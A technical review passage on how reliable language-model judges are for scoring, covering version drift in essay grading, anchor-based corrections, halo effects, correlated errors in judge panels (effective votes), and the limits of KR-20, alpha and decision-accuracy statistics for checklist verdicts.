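Human raters can become stricter or more lenient over time, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that their severity needs monitoring. A school that uses a language model faces a sharper version of the problem, because the provider replaces the model from time to time. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

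| Change | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

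All five shifts were larger than chance could explain, and they went in both directions. A school that tracked its average score across the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see it fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if its students' writing had not changed. None of the correlations moved by more than 0.03. The size and even the direction of a shift can depend on the task, since Sonnet 4.6 was on average slightly more lenient than Sonnet 4.5 on the English essays.

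Kappa changed detectably in four of the five cases, although by only 0.01 for the Opus models. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while kappa stays the same.

One judge became unavailable during the study. Every day or so, Sunkavalli had all the judges grade twelve fixed essays at temperature zero, to catch unannounced changes. Between the Portuguese and English parts, all twelve requests to Sonnet 4 failed because the platform, Amazon Bedrock, had classed it as a legacy model. AWS, the Amazon division that runs Bedrock, closes legacy models to new customers and may withdraw them from existing customers who have not used them for a long time. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Sonnet 4*, the model launched in May 2025 and reached the end of its life on October 14, 2026, so a school could not have used it to follow a group of students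 through two school years.

Because all the judges ran on one platform, Sunkavalli cannot tell whether a shift came from the model or from the way Amazon runs it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, removed this uncertainty by comparing fixed copies of open-weight models, which scored proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific justification for each. In a separate test through OpenAI's service, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on one set of proposals and 0.73 on a larger one.

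An update can also change how the proposals rank. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed with the new version. Some of this is ordinary noise, but the turnover was 12 to 35 percentage points higher than when one version scored the proposals twice.

### More runs do not correct a severe judge

Averaging runs made the judges' scores more repeatable. Sunkavalli measured this with a dependability coefficient, the reliability of a judge's average over k runs. Nine judges reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of the noise came from running the judges at temperature 0.7. At temperature zero, between 38% and 100% of the noise disappeared, depending on the judge, while average scores moved by at most 9 points. The temperature therefore affects the dependability figures but hardly changes the finding about severity.

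The averages were still inaccurate. On three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge's three-run average had a larger typical error (the root mean squared error) than one trained rater had against the other. On the Enem essays, Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points and Llama 3.3 had one of 183. Removing each judge's average difference from the human scores leaves errors of about 153 and 180 (for Sonnet 4.6, √(243² − 189²) ≈ 153). Sonnet 4.6 had the largest raw error but has the smallest once its severity is removed. Extra runs would not have removed that severity. Thresholds for replacing a human rater that limit the mean difference would have rejected Sonnet 4.6 on these essays, but could not have shown that its error was largely correctable.

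### Anchor essays and a monitor

Anchor essays are essays with trusted human scores that a school also gives to the judge. The simplest correction is to average the judge's differences from the human scores on the anchors and subtract the result from all its later scores. After the main study, Sunkavalli tested this on essays that the correction had not used:

| Correction | Typical error, average of the judges |
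|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, 10 anchors | 167 |
| Average difference, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Average difference, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Average and spread, 100 anchors | 154 |
| Whole score distribution, 100 anchors | 178 |

A rough calculation shows why adding anchors soon stops helping. A corrected judge still misses individual essays by about 160 points, so the estimated average difference has an error of about 160/√n with n anchors. That is 51 points for 10 anchors, 29 for 30 and 16 for 100. The two errors add as squares, so the total errors are about 168, 163 and 161 points, close to Sunkavalli's results. Thirty anchors remove nearly all the error that this correction can. The rest is the judge's disagreement with the human scores on particular essays, and some of that must be noise in the human scores.

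That remainder is too large for a pass-or-fail decision. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing score from Nova Lite. With 100 anchors that share fell to 10%, but the share that wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Zhang and Yang found a similar limit when they replaced one judge with another. Even a straight-line conversion from the old judge's scores to the new judge's, fitted on their whole expansion pool, explained less than 8% of the variation in how much proposals' scores changed.

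Anchors also help a school find out whether a rise in average scores comes from a change in its students or in its judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing fixed anchor items into the regular scoring. The items and their human scores never change, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge must have changed.

Sunkavalli used a paired t-test to detect version changes by comparing old and new scores for the same anchor essays. With twenty essays, the test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The exception was the 19-point shift between the Opus models. If the change in score varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over twenty essays has a standard error of 50/√20, or about 11 points, so a 19-point shift is easy to miss. With 100 essays the standard error is 5 points, and the test detected the Opus shift 99% of the time.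 Monitoring kappa was less sensitive. With twenty essays it detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time, and it doesn't provide a correction for the new scores.

### The halo result that reversed

A rater shows a halo effect when a general impression of an essay makes its sub-scores more alike. Eckes and Jin distinguish this illusory halo from true halo, which occurs because the traits themselves are related, as when good writers have both a wide vocabulary and good grammar. Correlations between sub-scores reflect both kinds, so Sunkavalli used residuals, the differences between the actual sub-scores and those the Rasch model predicts from quality, severity and difficulty. If a judge's residuals for one essay are all positive or all negative, the judge probably scored it on a general impression.

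The pre-registered test compared the judges' residual correlations on the Brazilian essays, 0.26 on average, with those of the trained raters on two sets of English essays, 0.15. Sunkavalli had decided in advance that a difference above 0.10 would count as excess halo, and the result barely passed. But the two groups had marked different essays in different languages with different guides. When Sunkavalli later had the judges score the same English traits as the raters, the result reversed:

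| | Judges (median) | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question open because the human raters' values were only 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included no other raters. The second comparison probably favors the judges, because the model estimates an essay's quality from all its scores, and here those scores came from eleven judges and only two people. A rater who disagreed with the judges about an essay as a whole would have residuals of the same sign on every trait, which looks like halo even if the rater was right.

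Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after a reviewer pointed out the mismatch, and admits that a clear failure of the first test might not have prompted a check. Sunkavalli worked alone, relying heavily on language models for data collection, analysis and drafting, and had no colleague to question such choices. The pre-registration date also rests on the author's own records. But Sunkavalli released all the scores and code, so others can repeat the calculations.

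Eckes and Jin describe a design for reducing halo in which a different rater scores each trait. This is expensive with people, but with a judge it takes only a separate call for each trait. Separate calls cut the median residual correlation of the six cheapest judges from 0.31 to 0.16, although one did not improve. Part of the drop may come from noise, because at temperature 0.7 separate calls have separate random errors. These lower the correlation between sub-scores even if the judge's general impression influences each of them as much as before.

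## A panel of nine judges and the assumption of independent errors

Extra runs cannot remove a judge's severity, but a panel of different judges might reduce it, because the errors of severe and lenient judges partly cancel out. The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority vote approaches certainty as voters are added, provided that each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. Inter-rater reliability is informative for a similar reason. If two raters who work separately give an essay the same score, the score probably reflects the essay, because their individual errors would seldom coincide. If they tend to make the same errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

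Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the assumption on nine language models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models judged pairs of sentences. Given "A man plays guitar on a stage", they had to decide whether "A man performs for an audience" follows, contradicts it, or is neutral (may or may not be true). The pairs came from ChaosNLI, which *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced and which has labels from 100 people for every item. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of its three parts, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the task is instead to choose the better of two explanations. The gold label was the one most of the 100 people chose.

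### The vote of nine

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Expected from nine independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Average correlation between two judges' errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

On MNLI, the nine judges together got two more items right than Qwen3-32B did alone. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel.

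The average judge was right on about 68% of the MNLI items. If nine such judges erred independently, at least five would be right on about 87% of the items. With three labels, four correct votes can also win, because the wrong votes may be split. Kohli's simulation allows for this, for each judge's typical confusions, and for three levels of difficulty based on how much people disagreed. It gives an expected accuracy of 94%.

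Independent judges with these accuracies would all be right on about 31 of the 1,000 items and would almost never all be wrong. In fact, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. On 29 of those 51 they chose the same wrong label, so 9% of unanimous verdicts were wrong.

### The effective number of votes

Code each judge's result on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these error scores have the same variance v for every judge, and that any two judges' errors correlate at r. The sum of k judges' errors then has k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, and the average has variance

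v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine judges with r = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.13 = 2.18. Survey statisticians use the same formula, which Leslie Kish popularized, for samples of people who resemble their neighbours.

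At a correlation of 0.391, two judges who are each wrong on 32% of the items are both wrong on about 19% of them, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent. Assuming equal variances does little harm here because the judges' error rates ranged only from 28% to 36%.

Kohli could not raise the number much. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left it between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

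### The same correlation in the Spearman-Brown formula

The Spearman-Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), equals the effective number of votes multiplied by r. For the nine judges it gives 2.18 × 0.391 = 0.85. This is the reliability of the panel's error count, the number of judges who get each item wrong. A second panel's error counts would therefore correlate with the first's at about 0.85, and the second panel of nine would largely repeat the first's mistakes. This correlation is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes interchangeable judges, so that any judge in one panel correlates with any judge in the other at 0.391. Correlations between the real pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

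| Judges | Effective votes | Reliability of the summed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 | 1.00 |

The first column of results levels off at 1/r while the second rises toward 1. Both results occur because all the judges share part of their error. An ordinary inter-rater study counts this shared error as true-score variance, so adding judges raises the measured reliability of the panel's scores but hardly changes their accuracy.

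Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, came close to running the second panel. They used 32 mostly newer models on 1,000 items from each of the same three sets. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both panels. The 32 judges had 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes on the three sets, fewer than Kohli's nine judges had. Solving the formula for r gives average error correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, all higher than in Kohli's panel. All 32 judges were wrong on 38 of the MNLI items.

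### Different companies, the same mistakes

Choosing models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the errors of the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44, as did those of the two Meta models, while the average for pairs from different families was 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

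Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same on a much larger scale, with over 350 models. For every pair of models they took the multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the wrong answers were identical:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
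| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. But the differences between pairs are informative. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. If so, replacing the members of a panel with better models will make their votes more accurate but less independent.

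Shared errors also distort a judge's scores for other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the gold labels and found that this judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two typical models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and a human rating correlated at about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret because both differences contain the same human error, so they would correlate even if the models erred independently. If the human rating were as noisy as the models' ratings, that correlation would be 0.5.

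### Hard items and disputed labels

The same objection applies to the majority label in ChaosNLI. If a label is doubtful, all the judges that sensibly disagree with it are counted as wrong together, which looks like a shared error. The MNLI and SNLI parts consist of items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so doubtful labels are common. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

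Doubtful labels cannot fully explain the low number of effective votes, however. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, where each judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed. The panel's accuracy on RewardBench was 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%.

Another reply is that people do not supply nine effective votes either. Kohli estimated the effective number of human votes by drawing ten labels for each item from its 100 human labels, and got 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The draws for any one item are independent, so the correlation between errors must come from differences between items. Many voters are wrong at once on an item that splits people 55 to 45, while almost none are wrong on an easy one.

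The human figures are therefore a better benchmark than nine for the judges' effective votes. Scaled from ten voters to nine, the human figures are about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, and the judges reach 40%, 51% and 64% of them. By this comparison, the judges still share more errors than we would expect from how hard the items are for people, but the deficit is much smaller than "two votes out of nine" suggests. Li and colleagues add that variation in difficulty can produce clusters of errors. Some items may be hard for models in ways that human disagreement does not reveal.

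Li and colleagues compare the panel's division of votes with the division among the 100 people, instead of using the majority label. A random sample of m people estimates that division with an average squared error proportional to 1/m, so the panel's error can be converted into the number of people who would do equally well. The 32 models did as well as 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A second measure, of how varied the judges' deviations were regardless of their effect on the average, gave 4.2 to 6.5 for the same votes. Both results are far below 32, but they differ, so a study that reports "effective votes" should specify what the votes are meant to estimate.

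### Panels that beat a large judge

The best-known evidence for panels comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel consisted of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. These are the kappas with human judgments on three sets of questions:

| | GPT-4 | Best panel member alone | Panel |
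|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 every time and cost less than a seventh as much. Its chatbot rankings were also closer to the public's, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4.

Kohli sees no conflict between the studies because Kohli reads Verga and colleagues as comparing the panel with the average judge. But they published each member's result, and the panel was within 0.014 of its best member on all three sets. The panel beat GPT-4 mostly because each small model alone was about as good as GPT-4 or better. GPT-4's weakness was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

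A panel that only equals its best member can still be useful, because nobody knows which member is best without human labels. In Kohli's study, the best member was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A mixed panel also dilutes each model's preference for its own answers. Verga and colleagues found that the panel's errors in estimating other models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

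In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) report a panel that clearly beat its best member. Its 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "color: silver". Their errors correlated at 0.36, which gives 2.6 effective votes, yet the majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average judge. Two panels with nearly the same error correlation can thus differ in whether they beat their best member, so the effective number of votes does not determine this.

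The size of the panel's lead is uncertain because the reference labels partly depended on the panel's votes. The researchers accepted a label without review when the majority vote matched the label their data generator had intended, which happened for 89% of the products. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12. Each wrong label counts as a success for the panel and as an error for any single judge that disagreed with it, so correcting these labels could only shrink the panel's lead or leave it unchanged.

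Results for models that answer questions themselves are mostly less favorable. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote beat the trio's best member in 10% of the trios on one benchmark, 5% on another and 0.6% on the third. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

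By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on reasoning problems, choosing the solution on which different models agreed became more accurate with each added model, and matched or beat models trained to check solutions. One likely reason is that these problems have many possible wrong answers. Two faulty calculations seldom produce the same wrong number, so a match is strong evidence that the answer is correct. When there are only two or three labels, or one tempting wrong option, models often agree on a wrong answer.

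### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Most judging tasks have no gold labels, so researchers may use agreement between models as a substitute. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example from math tutoring, in which three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items. The models agreed with each other at kappas of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60. Two human raters had agreed with each other at about 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so someone who saw only the agreement within each group would have trusted the models more than the people.

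Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured all three kinds of agreement on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in Indian languages, each scored by three people and five models. Two of the criteria were matters of judgment, and the third, task quality, was whether the answer met requirements that a rater could check. Spearman's correction, with the correlation within each group as that group's reliability, estimates how closely the judges' shared standard matches the people's:

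| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Shared standards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

The judges agreed with each other as well as people did on the first two criteria, so an inter-rater study of either group alone would have given almost the same coefficient. But the two groups agreed on partly different things. The correction assumes that the judges are interchangeable and that each person's errors are independent of the others'.

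The corrected figures are also the upper limits for a panel. On linguistic acceptability, the average score of any number of judges of this kind cannot correlate with the average human opinion above 0.58. One person's scores would correlate with it at √0.357, or 0.60, so even an unlimited panel would do only about as well as one human rater. On task quality, the panel's limit is 0.83 and one person reaches 0.69, so a large panel would do better than a single rater. Averaging more people's scores would bring the correlation closer to 1 on every criterion.

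## Checklist verdicts and the KR-20 coefficient

A checklist collects many verdicts from one judge, whereas a panel collects verdicts from several. It replaces the question of how good a response is with a series of yes/no questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations for which physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and a judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that most such benchmarks add up the verdicts, giving some criteria more points than others.

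The table of verdicts has the same form as the results of a school test, with responses in place of pupils and criteria in place of questions. Anyone can compute an internal-consistency coefficient from it without gold labels or a second run, but this coefficient is easily mistaken for the reliability of the judge.

### Alpha for yes/no items

Cronbach's alpha compares the variances of the single items with the variance of the total. If an item can only be 0 or 1, its variance depends only on p, the share of responses that score 1. The average score is p. A response with a 1 is 1 − p away from it, and a response with a 0 is p away, so the variance is

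p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Putting this into the formula for alpha with k items gives

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total)

KR-20 is so named because it was the twentieth formula in Kuder and Richardson's *The theory of the estimation of test reliability* (1937). *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (Cronbach, 1951) showed that alpha estimates the correlation between two random samples of items from the same universe. For a checklist, this is the correlation between the responses' totals on that checklist and on another with similar criteria.

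Suppose six responses get the following verdicts on a four-element checklist, and every verdict is correct:

| Response | Element 1 | Element 2 | Element 3 | Element 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the responses contain each element, so each column has a variance of 0.25 and the four variances add up to 1.00. The total scores have a variance of 1.67. KR-20 is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 1.00/1.67) = 0.53, although the scorer made no mistakes. The coefficient is below 1 because the elements rank the responses differently. For example, response 5 contains element 4, while the much better response 2 does not.

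### A judge and an error-free scorer with the same coefficient

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) found the same thing with a real judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with its own checklist of ten elements. Each answer contained a random subset of the elements, and Zhu usually replaced a missing element with a distractor, a sentence on the same point with different content. In one answer about refrigerators, the distractor was that evaporation releases heat into the interior, and the missing element was that the refrigerant absorbs heat. Because Zhu built the answers, the gold verdicts contain no annotation errors.

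Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each element was present. Its output was usable for 180 answers, or 1,800 verdicts, of which 4.72% were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts.

The gold value can be recovered from the mean and standard deviation of the answers' totals, without any information about the judges. The answers contained 5.51 of the ten elements on average, so the item variances add up to about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.47. The standard deviation of the totals was 2.16, which gives a variance of 4.67. KR-20 is then about 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67) = 0.52.

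### Where the judge's errors go

KR-20 divides the variation in the verdicts into differences between responses, differences between elements, and a residual. It has no separate part for the judge, because one judge with one prompt gave all the verdicts. Cronbach (1978) wrote that alpha describes "consistency of persons, over items, holding occasion fixed". A checklist study also holds the judge and its prompt fixed. Psychometricians call such conditions facets, and a study can estimate the variance from a facet only if it varies that facet.

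The judge's errors therefore end up in the other parts. If the judge accepts several absent elements in one response, that response looks better than it is, and KR-20 counts the extra points as a real difference between responses. If it accepts the same absent element in nearly every response, the element looks easy. Only isolated errors go into the residual, where they lower the coefficient.

Three imaginary judges of the six responses above illustrate this. Each wrongly accepts two absent elements, a different pair of responses or a single response in each case, and makes no other mistakes:

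| Scorer | Where the two errors are | Totals | Variance of totals | KR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold verdicts | No errors | 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| Judge A | Both in response 3 | 4, 3, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| Judge B | Responses 5 and 6 | 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.89 | −0.08 |
| Judge C | Responses 2 and 6 | 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.56 | 0.52 |

Each of the three judges is wrong on 2 of 24 verdicts and has item variances that add up to 0.94. Compared with the error-free scorer, Judge A has a higher KR-20 coefficient and Judge C has almost the same one.

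Haiku 4.5 was in much the same position as Judge C. When Zhu applied errors to the gold verdicts at random, at the judge's own rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average, and only 1.7% of the simulations reached the observed 0.522. The judge's real errors were concentrated, with 46 of the 85 falling on three of the 13 questions with usable output. A judge that is lenient on one question's checklist adds points to many answers to that question, which makes them look better than the other answers. The near-perfect match with the gold value is therefore partly a coincidence. The 95% interval for the difference between the judge's KR-20 and the gold value runs from −0.073 to +0.074, so the data do not rule out a modest effect of the errors.

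### Changing the answers and keeping the judge

Zhu also simulated sets of 210 answers in which the answers varied more or less in quality. Each simulated answer had its own probability of containing an element, drawn from a range centred on 0.5. With a spread of 0, every answer had a probability of 0.5. With a spread of 0.8, the probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.9. A simulated judge then reversed each verdict with a fixed probability. These are the average values of KR-20 over 60 simulations:

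| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

At the real judge's error rate of 4.72%, changing only the set of answers moves KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A sample's spread affects any reliability coefficient in this way.

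A short calculation reproduces the table. With a spread of s, the answers' probabilities have a variance of s²/12. Two elements of one answer share its probability, so their covariance is also s²/12. Each element has a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between two elements is s²/3. A judge that reverses verdicts with probability e shrinks the differences between answers by a factor of 1 − 2e. The correlation becomes

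r = (s × (1 − 2e))² / 3

and the Spearman-Brown formula for ten elements gives KR-20 = 10r / (1 + 9r). For s = 0.8 and e = 0.0472, r is 0.175 and KR-20 is 0.68.

The expected KR-20 depends on the spread s and the error rate e only through the product s × (1 − 2e). A spread of 0.6 with 10% errors and a spread of 0.8 with 20% errors both give a product of 0.48, so both have an expected KR-20 of 0.45. The coefficient alone therefore can't show which judge made twice as many errors.

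### Computing the coefficient on gold labels too

Zhu recommends that researchers compute every such coefficient again on gold verdicts and publish both values together. The second value is what a perfect scorer would get on the same responses. If a team reports a KR-20 of 0.52 and the gold value is also 0.52, readers will not take 0.52 as a sign of a poor judge.

A mismatch can reveal a judge's errors, but Judge C shows that a match does not make a judge accurate. The check is also harder to interpret outside a constructed data set, because the gold labels usually come from people, whose errors can raise or lower the second value. A team that has gold labels can also count the judge's errors directly, which is more useful than any coefficient.

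In Zhu's data, the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones, so all but one of its 85 errors were in the answer's favor. On average, it credited each answer with 0.46 too many elements. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five. The overall error rate of 4.72% doesn't show that the errors favored the answers or that many came from a few lines, and KR-20 doesn't measure the judge's errors at all.

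These rates are probably optimistic for checklists in general. Zhu's answers repeat the checklist's sentences word for word, so the judge mostly had to detect whether a sentence was there. *ExecRubrics* gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a real criterion, and judges have much more room for error on a criterion that vague. Zhu's experiment also used only one judge, which scored each answer once. Answers to the same question share a checklist, so the 180 answers form only 13 independent groups. These limitations affect the sizes of the error rates but not the algebra.

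### Two figures at a pass mark

Many checklists end in a decision, such as accepting every response with at least five of ten elements. Two more statistics from test theory seem to measure the accuracy of that decision, and neither needs gold labels.

The dependability index at a pass mark, written Φ(λ), comes from generalizability theory. Leaving out a small correction for sampling, it is

Φ(λ) = (V + D²) / (V + D² + error variance)

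where V is the true variance between responses and D is the distance between the average score and the pass mark λ. It is a ratio of squared distances, and not a probability. It is lowest when the pass mark is close to the average score, because D is then near zero.

Livingston-Lewis accuracy, from a 1995 article by Livingston and Lewis, treats the ten elements as a sample from a wider domain and estimates the probability that the decision on the sample matches the decision on the whole domain. Suppose an answer covers exactly half of the domain and the pass mark is five out of ten. The answer deserves to pass, but 38% of the time, ten elements drawn at random would include fewer than five that it covers, so even a scorer who made no mistakes would fail it that often.

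Zhu computed both statistics on the judge's verdicts and on the gold verdicts:

| Pass mark | Judge's decisions that match gold | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), gold | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

If these statistics measured scoring accuracy, the gold columns would all be 1.00. At pass marks of four and five, the judge has higher values than the error-free scorer. Livingston-Lewis accuracy is the right figure for a testing program that wants to know whether a candidate would also pass with other questions. For a team that will use the same ten elements every time, the sampling of elements is not a source of error.

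The second column leaves out the 30 answers for which the judge's output was unusable. Zhu could not determine whether the output was cut off, badly formatted, or a refusal. At a pass mark of five, counting those answers as wrong decisions lowers the judge's accuracy from 93% to 80%. Rejecting those answers, as an automatic system might, gives an accuracy of 85%.

### Judges compared by alpha

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses alpha to compare four judges, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard. Each judge rated models' answers against those of a fixed baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The researchers computed alpha for each criterion, with the questions as items. It was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style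 with all four judges, and lower for safety with some of them.

The argument for this comparison is that all four judges judged the same models on the same questions, so a difference in alpha between two judges must come from the judges. Zhu accepts this but objects that the judge with the higher alpha may not be more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha, as with Judge A.

The level of alpha is harder to interpret than the comparison. With 500 questions, alpha reaches 0.90 when the average correlation between two questions is only about 0.02. The models also ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and almost any judge can tell those apart. Feuer and colleagues combine alpha with other measures in an index of "psychometric validity", in which an alpha of 0.70 counts as 0 and one of 0.95 as 1. They define the index for a whole setting, including the questions and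 the models compared, but a reader who sees a chart with one bar per judge could easily mistake it for a property of the judge alone.

In addition to alpha, Feuer and colleagues examined the rank correlations between judges' scores on different criteria, and most were above 0.93. A judge's correctness and style scores may therefore both reflect the same general impression, even if each has an excellent alpha.

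They also tested whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their five criterion scores. A regression on those scores left 26% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 87% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1 without its reasoning mode. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that judges do not apply their own rubric. Part of the gap may instead arise because the prompt told the judges to decide for each task how much each criterion should count. A regression with the same weights for every question would not fit a judge that did so. DeepSeek-R1 also failed to give a usable score in 13% to 17% of these judgments, and the researchers recorded each failure as a tie.

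### Prompt versions as test items

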